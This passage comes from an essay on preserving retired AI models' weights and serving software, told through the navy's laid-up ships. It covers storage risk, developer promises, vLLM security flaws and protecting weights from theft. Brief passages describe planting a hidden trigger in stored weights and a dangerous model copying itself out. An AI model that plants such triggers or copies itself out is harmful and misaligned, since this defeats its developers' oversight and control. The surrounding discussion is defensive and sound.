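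At Microsoft, which sells access to many of the same models, a fine-tuned version can stay available after general access to its base model ends. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, by a Microsoft employee (davevoutila, 2026), gives 31 March 2027 as the last date for running fine-tuned GPT-4o there. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 can be run for a year after training on that model ends. OpenAI's choice was therefore commercial or operational rather than technically necessary. It is unclear from OpenAI's notices whether it still has the fine-tuned files.

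### Why bits keep better than timber

Storage media decay too, as disks fail, tapes degrade, and stray errors can change bits. But an exact copy of a file costs very little to make, whereas a second *Victory* would have had to be built from scratch. *Proof of retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of storing a multi-terabyte model at a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies. Even ten times that would be tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

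Damage to a file is also much easier to find than dry rot, which could be hidden inside a timber that looked sound. A fixity check reads every bit of the file and will almost certainly reveal a change to even one, and the archivist can then replace the bad copy with a good one. But if the developer archived an incomplete or wrong file in the first place, that file will still pass the check.

Suppose a developer keeps three copies, each with a 1% chance of loss in any year, and the losses are independent. The chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

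That figure assumes that somebody checks the copies every year and replaces any that have failed. With yearly replacement, the chance of losing every copy over thirty years is about 0.003%. If nobody checks for thirty years, each copy has a 26% chance of failing, and the chance of losing all three is about 1.8%, nearly 600 times higher. Stored files therefore need regular attention, as laid-up ships did, although a computer can do the yearly check in a few hours and a ship needed a gang of men.

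If there is also a 0.1% yearly chance of an event that destroys all three copies at once, the total yearly risk rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the shared cause. A fourth copy would cut the chance of losing every copy to separate failures to one in a hundred million, but would leave the total almost unchanged. Over thirty years, the chance of losing the model is about 3%.

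These percentages are invented, but the shared cause dominates unless it is rarer than one in a million a year, and several plausible causes are surely more common than that:

- A court or regulator orders the company to delete the model.
- The company goes bankrupt, and whoever takes over its assets stops paying for storage.
- A faulty clean-up script deletes every copy it can reach.
- All the copies sit in one cloud account, and the provider closes it.
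- One key encrypts all the copies, and somebody loses it.

The navy had shared causes as well. Spreading the fleet across several yards was little help when wartime builders everywhere had used green timber.

A developer can guard against the script and the closed account by using separate providers, keeping one copy offline and requiring two people to approve a deletion. These measures don't help if the company fails. To survive that, the weights need a copy that somebody else owns, but each additional copy gives thieves another target. A deletion order might also cover the outside copy.

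### What developers have promised

Anthropic made the clearest promise in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025. The company will keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. It will store the weights with a report on each model's time in service, including an interview with the model.

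Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to think and behave, restated the promise with two changes. It allows deletion in "extreme cases", such as a legal requirement, and adds that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. These changes openly address two of the shared causes above. But in the second case Anthropic only says it will try, and it has not named anyone to take over the files.

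Anthropic's promise covers the weights and the report, with no mention of tokenizers, templates, serving code or customers' fine-tuned versions. Anthropic presumably keeps much of this too, and it has kept enough to run one retired model. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. The company did not commit to doing the same for other models.

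Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is keeping its word about the rest. *Proof of retention* suggests a public version of the fixity check:

1. When the developer archives a model, it publishes the file's fingerprint.
2. At regular intervals it publishes a short mathematical proof that it still holds a file matching that fingerprint.
3. Anyone can verify the proof, which reveals nothing about the weights.

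A developer could cheat by registering and keeping a file full of zeros, so an outside auditor would have to confirm that the registered file was the real model. The scheme would also not show that the model still runs. But it would let people partly check a promise they otherwise have to take on trust, and the cryptographic methods already exist.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI appear to have made no comparable public promise. When Anthropic made its commitment, the blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that it went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. OpenAI does say in its notices that "in some cases" a customer may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. It must therefore keep the weights of some retired models for a while, but it has not said publicly which ones or for how long.

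Meta and xAI have protected some of their models by publishing the weights. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* points out that no single company can switch off a Llama model once Meta has released it. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* cites xAI's releases of Grok-1 in March 2024 and "Grok-2.5" in August 2025. These models survive because other people have copies, so this protection doesn't extend to any model that either company keeps closed.

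### The campaign over GPT-4o's weights

GPT-4o's users have spent more than a year trying to get such a promise, or something better, from OpenAI. The company removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days after an outcry. It removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, on the grounds that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition started that month, disputed the figure because ChatGPT had been automatically switching people to GPT-5 models and free users could not select GPT-4o at all.

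The campaigners gradually asked for less. A petition from April 2025 asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT, and QbitAI counted 23,930 signatures on it by 11 October 2026. *Save GPT-4o*, which asked for the weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence, had 472. The older petition had been open much longer, but the gap suggests that most supporters wanted to talk to the model and had little use for its files. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits almost any use, or else to promise publicly not to delete the weights.

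In October a supporter called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models while keeping its training data, methods and internal tools secret. Nobody could run the weights without also having the tokenizer and a description of the architecture. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a developer called Lify asked OpenAI to disclose whether it keeps or deletes the weights and to publish a clear policy, but did not ask for access. Lify also asked for a minimum standard of documentation before any major model retires, and for a review period in which researchers and civil society could comment.

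OpenAI had not responded to the campaign by 11 October, according to QbitAI, and no later reply is known. On 14 October it announced that it would remove the remaining text versions of GPT-4o from its developer service on 14 January 2027. That gave customers three months' notice, although OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models is six months.

There are serious objections to publishing GPT-4o. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits that November alleged that the model had manipulated users' emotions during long conversations. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the campaign was evidence of the problem, because the model pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. The coalition answered that OpenAI's own safety report had rated GPT-4o a low risk for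 cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. But the report also rated it a medium risk for persuasion, which is much closer to the harm alleged in the lawsuits.

These are reasons not to publish GPT-4o, but they hardly count against keeping it. The weights could even be useful evidence in court. vale.rocks' *AI model history is being lost* argues that retiring models reduces accountability because people lose access to ones that might bring their makers bad press. Promising not to delete the weights would cost OpenAI little more than storage. The company may be wary of a promise that a court could force it to break, but Anthropic dealt with that by adding an exception.

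### An outside custodian or open release

The research case for preserving old models in some form is fairly uncontroversial, and the dispute is mostly over who should hold the files. Johnson and Obradovich (2024), in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, argued for ways of retiring models that respect developers' interest in restricting access and still let scientists study old versions.

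A copy held by an outside custodian could outlast the developer. Zvi suggested that Anthropic arrange for others to take over its old models if the company fails. In *On Deprecations*, Tessera and Janus (2025) argue that storage is not enough, because a promise that a model can come back is worth little if it never does. They propose that a non-profit foundation, or a team within the developer, keep old models running for small numbers of users. An in-house team would protect trade secrets better than a foundation but would disappear with the company. Tessera and Janus are not neutral, because their organisation, Anima Labs, has offered to help set up such a foundation.

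A custodian would need secure storage, steady funding and staff, and it too could go bankrupt. It would also learn how the developer builds its models, unless it held only an encrypted copy and somebody else held the key. *Proof of retention* proposes instead that the developer prove it still holds the file, because this creates no new copies to steal. That is an advantage while the developer is in business, but the proof would not keep the model available after the company closed.

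Open release gives the best protection against losing every copy to the same cause, because thousands of people in many countries can hold copies, but it is irreversible. Zvi thought it unreasonable to ask this of Anthropic, since it would expose trade secrets. He also doubted that it would be good for the models' welfare, because anyone could then do anything to them. An independent Dutch developer's *Proposal* asked Google to release Gemini 2.5 under a restricted licence when it retired, and argued that this would shift responsibility for safety to the users. A company already facing lawsuits over a model could hardly rely on that argument. Google is not known to have replied.

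The broader safety objection is that nobody can control a model after its release. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI called open release a risk that makes AI "ungovernable". Ball was discussing Kimi K3, a new Chinese model close to the best American ones, and added that he might accept the extra risk from a model at that level. An old model usually adds less risk, because people who want to misuse AI can already download something stronger. Tessera and Janus make a similar point about keeping old models in service. The argument is convincing for cyberattacks and weapons, where capability matters most, but much less so for emotional dependence, because people became attached to GPT-4o for qualities they did not find in its more capable successors.

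In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom objects even to private storage in some cases. If a developer discovered after release that a model could help build biological weapons, keeping the weights might be reckless, since someone could steal them or the model might copy itself out. Haggstrom concluded that Anthropic should not have made its commitment. Anthropic later published an exception for extreme cases, which gives it some room to delete such a model, though the only example it gives is a legal order. A reader of Haggstrom's post suggested keeping the dangerous model offline for researchers to study and setting a date for deleting it. The developer can fully delete a model only while it knows where every copy is, so it would have to settle whether the model is dangerous before giving the weights to anyone else.

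## Keeping old serving software usable and dealing with its unpatched flaws

Software drift can affect a stored serving stack in two ways, even if the stack passes every fixity check. The stack can fail to start, because its developer wrote it for particular processors and drivers that manufacturers stop supporting after some years. It can also become dangerous, because people keep finding security flaws in it.

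### How the layers drift apart

A serving stack has five main layers, and each depends on the ones below it.

| Layer | Job | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | Sets out the calculations for one architecture | The code for a Llama model |
| Inference engine | Loads the weights, groups users' requests and manages memory | vLLM, a widely used open-source engine |
| Numerical libraries | Provide fast routines for the arithmetic | PyTorch, cuDNN |
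| Driver | Passes instructions from the software to the processor | Nvidia's driver |
| Accelerator | Does the arithmetic | Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) |

Nvidia is withdrawing support for three older generations of GPU, called Maxwell, Pascal and Volta, in stages. According to Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*, version 13.0 of CUDA, the toolkit programmers use to build software for its GPUs, can no longer build programs for these chips. That version came out in 2025. Programs built with older versions still run, and Nvidia will support the last driver for the chips until mid-2028. Volta dates from 2017, so a developer who stored a finished program with some Volta chips would have had about eleven years of driver support.

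PyTorch, the library on which many language models run, began dropping the same chips sooner. In release 2.8 its developers removed Maxwell and Pascal from the builds for CUDA 12.8 but restored Volta, according to *CUDA toolkit version and architecture support update*. They removed Volta again in release 2.11. *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that new versions of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines, no longer worked with Volta, so PyTorch could not update cuDNN while it supported the chip. In April 2026 the team stopped producing the CUDA 12.8 builds, as announced in *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*. PyTorch still offers a legacy build for CUDA 12.6 that works with all three chip generations.

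The main PyTorch builds therefore stopped supporting Volta GPUs at least two years before Nvidia's driver support was due to end. Anyone planning to keep a model runnable needs to track every layer of software it depends on, because the first to drop its hardware may not be the one with the best-publicised end date.

Drift can also make unchanged code unsafe. PyTorch 2.8.0 turned off by default a check on sparse tensors, which compactly store arrays made up mostly of zeros. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*, a list of security notices about vLLM, reports that an attacker could then send vLLM a malformed array, corrupt the server's memory and possibly run code on it.

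Fixing version numbers does not always keep a model's files from changing. vLLM lets an operator pin a model to one reviewed version, but GitLab lists a flaw that made the engine ignore the pin for some files, so it could still fetch newer code, image processors or even some weights from an online repository. A developer who freezes a stack should store a copy of every file the model needs, then start the model once offline, which would quickly reveal anything missing.

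Engineers raised similar problems in an online discussion of Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights. One wrote that a company that keeps serving old models must either keep old code branches and tests in its main codebase or split the codebase in two. Either way, it must support the old code indefinitely, which takes engineers' time from more urgent work. The engineer added that leaving working software alone doesn't solve the problem, because "something else will change and break everything".

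Another participant asked whether a container, which packages a program with its libraries and operating-system files, would solve this. The reply was that it would greatly reduce the work but not end it. The company would still replace its GPUs every few years, and new ones often break old software or make it run very inefficiently. Somebody might also have to open the container to patch a critical security flaw. A container also normally relies on the host machine's driver, so it does not freeze the two lowest layers.

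Tessera and Janus agree that most of the cost of keeping a model in service comes from maintaining software, but they think the work can be small. They cite Amazon Bedrock, where customers could pay in advance for dedicated capacity and Amazon started copies of a model from a fixed image, with little work for Anthropic. This is reasonable evidence about the years in which a cloud company keeps the same kind of chip. It does not show what happens when the company replaces those chips, and Amazon's own engineers still have to maintain the underlying machines.

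### Known flaws in one release from early 2025

vLLM 0.7.3 came out in February 2025, so it is about the age of the software that a developer might freeze for a model retiring now. Security specialists score flaws from 0 to 10, and call a score of 7 or more high and 9 or more critical. Since that February, public databases have listed at least nine high or critical flaws that clearly affect 0.7.3. Six of the nine have a critical rating.

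Most of these flaws involve the connections between machines. When a model is spread over several servers, the servers exchange data, and vLLM sent some of it in a form that could run commands on the receiving server. Anyone who could reach the connection could take over the server. OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) and *PYSEC-2025-42* (2025), both from a database of flaws in open-source software, describe this problem in vLLM's link to Mooncake, an add-on that moves a model's working memory between servers. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) describes it in a component called PyNcclPipe and lists 0.7.3 among the affected releases.

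Two high-rated flaws affect clusters that split one model across several machines. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes a flaw that left a channel meant for the cluster's own machines open to any computer that could reach the main server. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) describes one that let an attacker run code, but only through vLLM's original "V0" engine. vLLM's developers turned V0 off by default in release 0.8.0, so a frozen copy of 0.7.3 would still use it.

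Some of the ratings are open to dispute. OSV's *GHSA-pgr7-mhp5-fgjp* (2025) rates a sixth flaw in the data-exchange code as critical, but vLLM's maintainers reply that vLLM does not use the code in the dangerous way described.

The remaining three flaws concern requests from users. *vLLM*, an entry in the security tracker of the free operating system NixOS, reports that people could use a server without its access key in releases from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. vuln.today's *Vllm* lists two flaws that start at 0.7.3 itself, both on servers whose models accept images or other media. One lets an attacker exhaust the server's memory with oversized settings. The other lets an attacker run code if the operator has chosen to trust code supplied with the model and the attacker can alter that code. vLLM's developers scored the second flaw's severity at 9.2, while Corgea, a security company, lists it at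 8.1.

A text-only model on a single machine, with no add-ons, would probably be exposed only to the missing key check. Frontier models are more likely to need several machines and to accept images, so more of the listed flaws would apply to them.

The true total is probably higher than nine. vuln.today has about two dozen more high or critical entries from 2026 that give the vLLM release that fixed the flaw but not the one that introduced it. If all of them applied to 0.7.3, the total would be in the thirties, but some are in features that vLLM did not yet have. Snyk, another security company, had counted a similar number of flaws, three critical and seven high, in the slightly older release 0.6.6.post1 from December 2024 by about late 2025 (*vllm vulnerabilities*).

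vLLM is only a stand-in for the engines that closed-model developers run. Outsiders can't read private code, which makes flaws harder for attackers to find. It also means that fewer people look for flaws and report them, so a private engine with no published notices may still have many.

### How quickly people are finding flaws

Reports of flaws in vLLM rose steeply during 2026. Across all severity levels, vuln.today lists three from January, eight from August, 29 from September and 37 from the first 26 days of October.

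AI tools that search code for flaws probably account for some of this, but it is unclear how much. vLLM also added many features during the year, and many of the new flaws are in those features. X41, a security firm, found the missing key check while auditing source code. Publication dates also exaggerate the October peak. Ten of that month's entries appeared in the same minute, and five of them concerned flaws that vLLM's developers seem to have fixed by July.

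The increase has been much smaller for an old release. Only two of October's twenty high or critical entries, the ones whose version ranges start at 0.7.3, clearly affect it. But researchers mostly examine current versions, so an old release may contain flaws that nobody is looking for.

A developer could copy each security fix back into a frozen stack, but the first fix is sometimes incomplete, and the developer would then have to copy a later one too. GitLab lists several cases in which vLLM's developers repaired a flaw and missed a similar one nearby. In one, they added a time limit to two components that process users' search patterns but not to a third, so one request could still stall the server.

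### Old checkpoints that can run code

The weights themselves can be a hazard, depending on their file format. Developers save a model's weights in files called checkpoints, and many older checkpoints use Python's general-purpose pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, but these can include unrelated commands, which the computer runs as it opens the file.

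GitLab lists an early flaw in which vLLM opened downloaded checkpoints without protection against malicious code. vLLM's developers then turned on a PyTorch option meant to accept only weights, but a malicious file could bypass that option in PyTorch versions before 2.6.0. A stack frozen with one of those versions would keep the faulty protection.

Smaller files can also be dangerous. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes a flaw that let a model's configuration file make vLLM run code from another repository, even if the operator had forbidden outside code. The American standards agency NIST reports in *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) that a malicious model could also run code in vLLM releases before 0.22.0 if the operator had started Python in its optimised mode, which skips some checks.

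A checkpoint poses little risk to the developer that made it if its fingerprint still matches. The risk is greater when the fingerprint is missing or the file has come back from an outside custodian. The simplest precaution is to convert the weights at retirement to a format such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and their labels. The new file will have a different fingerprint, so the archivist should record both fingerprints and check that the numbers are identical in the two files.

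### Freezing, porting or emulating

A developer can deal with drift by freezing the old stack and isolating it from the internet, porting the model to software that engineers still maintain, or writing a program that imitates the old machine.

| Choice | Gains | Costs | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and isolate | Little work at first; answers stay closest to the originals | Needs old chips and a working driver; known flaws remain | Driver support is about to end; spare chips are running out; nobody can rebuild the container |
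| Port | Runs on new chips; gets current security fixes | Engineers must test every update; answers may change slightly | Engineers turn off the old model's tests; the engine is about to lose a feature the model needs |
| Emulate | Needs no old chips and no new model code | Very slow; known flaws remain inside the imitation | Comparing the model with its reference outputs takes months |

An isolated model still has to receive requests, so the usual arrangement would be to put a small, well-maintained program in front of the old stack. This program would check who sent each request, accept only plain text of limited length and pass that on. vLLM's missing key check would then matter much less, because the front program would do that job. It would also block most of the attacks that use images, audio or unusual settings.

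Some attacks would still get through. NixOS's *Nixpkgs security tracker* lists a flaw, present in version 0.7.3, that let ordinary text crash the server if it contained the marker a model uses for an image. The front program would have to remove such markers. GitLab describes an arithmetic error that could put part of one user's answer into another's when the server processed their requests together. The operator could avoid this by running one request at a time. Restrictions like these would suit a few researchers but not a public service.

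Porting deals with most of the known flaws, because other people maintain the engine the model then runs on. But the old model then depends on those maintainers' decisions. According to vuln.today, vLLM's developers closed one flaw in release 0.24.0 by removing the affected component, a connector between servers. Anyone whose model relied on that connector had to find another way to run it. Each old model on a shared engine also adds testing to every update, which helps explain Anthropic's statement that cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

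Emulation works well for old video games because modern computers are vastly faster than the consoles they imitate, but a retired frontier model needs a great deal of computing even on the chips its developer chose for it. Suppose the model originally produced 50 tokens a second and an emulator ran it a thousand times slower. A 500-token answer would then take nearly three hours, and 1,000 reference outputs of that length would take almost four months on one machine. These speeds are invented, but chip designers' detailed GPU simulations are also far too slow to serve a large model.

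Models also need emulation of the original machine less than games do, because engineers can rewrite a model's calculations for another processor. Nvidia offers a partial substitute for emulation too. Developers can include PTX in a program, an intermediate code that later drivers can translate for chips that did not exist when the program was built. Not every program includes it, though. Among the builds planned for PyTorch 2.11, only the Linux build for CUDA 13.0 did. Code tuned closely to one generation of chip also may not translate well.

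For most retired models, it probably makes sense to freeze the serving software first and port the model later. Freezing costs little in the year or two after retirement, when the old chips are still in use. Engineers can test a port best while the frozen stack still runs, because they can send both versions the same prompts. Once the last compatible chip is gone, they can compare the port only with saved reference outputs. A developer should therefore port the model, or at least decide whether to, before the hardware is gone, even if nobody needs the model then.

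### What AI agents have done to the cost of porting

Until recently, the expense of rewriting old software was a good reason to freeze it, but AI agents have reduced that expense considerably. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, using Claude for much of the work. He wanted to stop a long series of crashes caused by memory-handling errors.

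The port took less than two months. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that Sumner first promised an account of it on 9 May and published one on 8 July, a longer period than the port itself took. According to another programmer's post, freek.dev's *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Claude helped make the rewrite realistic without pausing work on new features for a year.

Sumner is not neutral. He discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. But there is outside evidence that the Rust version works. Willison searched the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files and the number of an unreleased Bun version. He concluded that the Rust version was already running on millions of devices.

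Sumner had advantages that engineers reviving a retired model may lack:

- Bun had a large set of tests that a correct program passes and a faulty one fails. Inference code has no such exact standard, because two correct versions can round numbers differently and occasionally choose different words.
- Sumner had been writing Bun's code since 2021 and was still working on it. A retired model's engineers may have moved on.
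- Bun changed its programming language but still ran on ordinary processors. Moving a model to a new accelerator can mean rewriting routines that engineers tuned to the old chip, where a correct version may still be too slow to use.

Releasing the port also took longer than writing it. Willison described how Sumner used trial runs and reviewers told to look for faults. On 19 July, more than two months after Sumner first promised an account of the port, the public could still get the Rust version only as a test release. The wait may have had other causes, but a company reviving a model should not expect to return it to service as soon as the agents finish writing the code.

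Porting a model should be easier in one respect, because engineers only have to rewrite the code for one architecture and any special routines it uses, not the whole engine. The Bun rewrite is therefore good evidence that an agent could produce a first version of a port cheaply, but much weaker evidence that the port would run efficiently or that its answers would match the original's closely enough.

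### Why an idle stack is unlike an idle hull

A ship laid up in Ordinary could rot in any wet season, but a stored serving stack has no connection to the internet, so its flaws can't hurt anyone until somebody starts it. An engineer who stored vLLM 0.7.3 in February 2025 and connected it to the internet in December 2026 would expose all of its flaws at once, and attackers would have had up to 21 months to study the published ones.

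Unpatched flaws are closer to obsolescence than to rot. The serving software hasn't changed since the developer stored it, but potential attackers know far more about it. An engineer who inspected the stored files would find nothing wrong, and would have to compare the list of components with current security notices to find the flaws.

Rebuilding an old stack can be risky even before it serves a request. Developers often store only the recipe for a container, not the finished container, and the recipe downloads each component by name. According to vuln.today, a recipe in vLLM releases before 0.22.1 listed a component whose name nobody had registered in Python's main public library. An attacker who registered the name could have run code on every machine that used the recipe. The longer a recipe sits unused, the more of its names may have lapsed or been registered by someone else. Storing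 the finished container avoids this risk.

The difference makes cold storage cheaper than the Ordinary. The navy had to spend money on every laid-up ship every year or lose it, while a developer can leave dozens of stacks unpatched and repair only the one it needs. But the developer has to make those repairs at the start of an emergency, when it has the least time. A model on warm standby needs patches throughout the year, because its stack is already running and an attacker may be able to reach it.

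Delay made a ship more expensive to repair, but porting a model to a new software stack may become cheaper each year as AI agents improve. A developer could therefore gain by waiting, as long as it still has working chips for the old stack and someone who understands how the model ran on them.

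## Protecting stored weights from theft and tampering

In June 1667, during the Second Anglo-Dutch War, a Dutch fleet sailed up the River Medway and attacked the English navy's largest ships, which were laid up at Chatham with hardly anyone aboard. The Dutch burned three of them and towed away a fourth, *Royal Charles*. The raid is a clear case of an enemy reaching ships in storage, but it happened in wartime and decades before the eighteenth-century Ordinary, so it is poor evidence of how safe laid-up ships usually were.

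The government had chosen to lay up the ships to save money. According to History of Parliament's *The Dismissal of Clarendon* (2017), it had run out. *The Raid on the Medway*, a chapter on the campaign, describes the plan for 1667, which was to keep all the large warships in port, send out a few small, fast ships against Dutch merchants, and rely on coastal defences.

The Duke of Albemarle, whom the king sent to take command, told the Commons that October that he had found "scarce Twelve" of the 800 men on the dockyard's payroll there. According to his statement, reproduced in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 9*, the yard's men had made off with most of the thirty boats meant for the defence, and Peter Pett, the resident commissioner, had used some to remove his own belongings. No guns covered the chain across the river. Pett sent thin deal planks for the gun platforms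 although the yard had plenty of oak, and the guns' wheels sank through them at every shot.

Pett received orders in March to move *Royal Charles* farther up the river, but by June he had not done it. When he finally offered to move her, Albemarle refused him the boats, then changed his mind on learning that the ship had no powder or shot. She was still there when two Dutch fireships broke the chain with their weight. Her boatswain and gunner said they had twice tried to burn her before the Dutch took her.

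Albemarle had commanded the defence and had good reason to blame Pett, whom the Commons arrested after hearing the statement. But according to the same *House of Commons Journal*, a committee of inquiry reported the following February that the disaster was "chiefly occasioned by the Neglect of finishing the Fort at Sheernesse", at the river's mouth. The builders had seldom used more than ten men, though others were available, and the committee thought they could have finished the fort in three weeks.

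The committee also criticised the navy for having 18,000 men in pay on scattered ships and too few ships guarding the Thames and Medway. Many sailors had received tickets instead of money and had to sell them for between half and three quarters of their value. Some joined the Dutch, and the committee reported that people had seen discontented English seamen with them at Chatham. According to Pepys Diary, this and another investigation led to an inquiry into the Navy Board.

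### A theft that leaves the original behind

The theft of a model is harder to notice than the loss of *Royal Charles*, which everyone at Chatham could see, because the thief takes a copy. The developer's own files stay in place and still pass every fixity check, so the developer may learn of the theft only when the thief uses or sells the model, if at all.

The captured ship was also of little use to the Dutch. She was too deep for their shallow coastal waters, so they showed her to visitors and scrapped her in 1672. A stolen model, by contrast, would run as well for the thief as for its developer. The American research organisation RAND (2024) listed only two things a thief would need besides the weights: computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights. The thief could then use the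 model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

England rebuilt its fleet within a few years and raised some of the ships that its own men had sunk to keep them from the Dutch. But a developer cannot recall a stolen model, and deleting its own copy would leave the thief with the only one. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. RAND cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

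An intruder might instead change the weights and leave them in place. A little extra training can give a model a hidden trigger, such as a phrase that makes it write insecure code, while its other answers stay almost the same. Users might notice the change in a model in service, but nobody uses a model in cold storage. The change could therefore go unnoticed until the developer brought the model back, perhaps in an emergency with little time for tests.

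### Guarding a model that nobody is using

A retired model should be easier to guard than one in service. RAND assumed that frontier models had to stay online for customers, and staying online limits how far a developer can isolate them. A model in cold storage has no customers, so it doesn't need to be reachable from the internet.

| Protection | What it does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
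| Few access paths | Shuts out most outsiders and most staff | Someone with access steals the weights |
| Offline copies | Stop theft over a network | Someone carries the drive away |
| Encryption | Makes a stolen file useless without the key | A thief gets the key, or the developer loses it |
| Split keys | Stop one person from stealing or losing the key | Several holders conspire, or all leave |
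| Signed fingerprints | Reveal changes to the weights | Copying leaves no trace in the file; old signatures become forgeable |
| Access logs | Record who read or copied the files | Nobody reads the log, or an intruder edits it |

The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed about how many people should have access to a frontier model's weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought that limit unnecessary or impractical. Much of the disagreement was about lost productivity, which hardly matters for a model that nobody is working on, so two or three archivists and a deputy would probably be enough.

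Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable governments, proposes building this limit into the hardware so that no intruder can switch it off. Sending out two terabytes of weights would take about 27 minutes at ten gigabits a second, but about 185 days at one megabit a second. The method works when the weights are much larger than the answers the model has to send out. A model in cold storage sends no answers, so the developer can disconnect the machine altogether.

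Once the stored weights are disconnected from the network, the physical drive becomes the easiest thing to steal, because a drive holding a few terabytes fits in a coat pocket. A draft standard would require two people to authorise critical operations on a protected model. The security measures in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for AI developers, include a register of every device and place that holds the weights. Without a register, an engineer's forgotten test copy could remain on an ordinary server for years after the official copy had gone into a vault.

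Suspicious access is also easier to notice in the logs of a stored model. The weights of a busy model are loaded many times a day, so an extra read is hard to spot, but an archived file might be opened only once a month for its fixity check, and any other access would be worth investigating. The person doing the check doesn't need the decryption key, because a fingerprint of the encrypted file will show whether it has changed.

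The weights are most exposed when the developer brings the model back and has to decrypt them. Confidential computing reduces this risk by keeping them inside a protected part of the processor that even the machine's operator can't read. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among security measures and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, on the advice of more than twenty experts. Some of the authors disclose that they work for a company that sells AI security services, but RAND's experts had also strongly favoured confidential computing two years earlier.

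An old model may not be able to use this feature. Nvidia's Volta chips predate it, so a developer that freezes a serving stack on them would have to rely on locked doors and a disconnected network. Porting the model to newer chips would improve its security as well as its software.

### Keeping a key secret without losing it

Extra copies make a model harder to lose but easier to steal. If a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing a given copy, keeping three copies raises the chance of a theft to about 3% a year. RAND warned that a thief could ignore a well-guarded copy and target a less secure one elsewhere.

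An encrypted copy of the weights is useless without the key, so the developer can keep as many copies as it likes and concentrate on guarding the key, which is only 32 bytes long. But if the developer loses the key, it can't decrypt any of the copies.

RAND's strictest security level puts secrecy first, with an "irrecoverable key policy" that rules out any alternative way in and any means of retrieving a lost key. This may suit a model in daily use, whose staff would notice a problem with the key immediately. For a model that must last thirty years, losing the key would have the same effect as deleting the model. The Commission's code has a milder version of the same problem. It recommends keeping keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip fitted to a particular computer, but an archive will outlast many computers. The developer therefore needs another copy of the key, which someone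 could steal.

Splitting the key is a good way to reduce both risks. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard method in 1979, which works like this for five pieces of which any three are enough:

1. The computer turns the key into a number and draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number.
2. It picks five other points on the curve and gives one to each of five holders.
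3. Three points fix a parabola exactly, so any three holders can redraw the curve and read off the key.
4. Two points fit endlessly many parabolas. The real method uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, which makes every possible key equally likely to someone with only two points.

Suppose that each key or piece has a 5% chance of being lost during the storage period, and losses are independent. A developer with a single key has a 5% chance of losing the model. With five pieces, it loses the model only if it loses three or more of them. The chance is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² for exactly three, plus 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 for exactly four, plus 0.05⁵ for all five. The total is about 0.12%, or one in 860.

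If a thief also has a 5% chance of getting each key or piece, the choices compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Chance that the developer loses the key | Chance that a thief gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| Five full copies of the key | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Five pieces, all needed | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Five pieces, any three needed | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The percentages are invented, and the assumption that losses are independent matters more than the exact numbers. At Chatham nearly all of the 800 men were missing on the same day. If five employees of one company hold the pieces and the company fails, all five may leave in the same week. A 1% chance of that would raise the total risk from 0.12% to about 1.1%.

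The holders should therefore have as little in common as possible. A developer might keep two pieces and give the others to a law firm, a bank and an outside custodian in another country. Holders retire and firms merge, so somebody has to check from time to time that at least three pieces still work. The developer can then issue a new set and have the old one destroyed.

### How strong a guard

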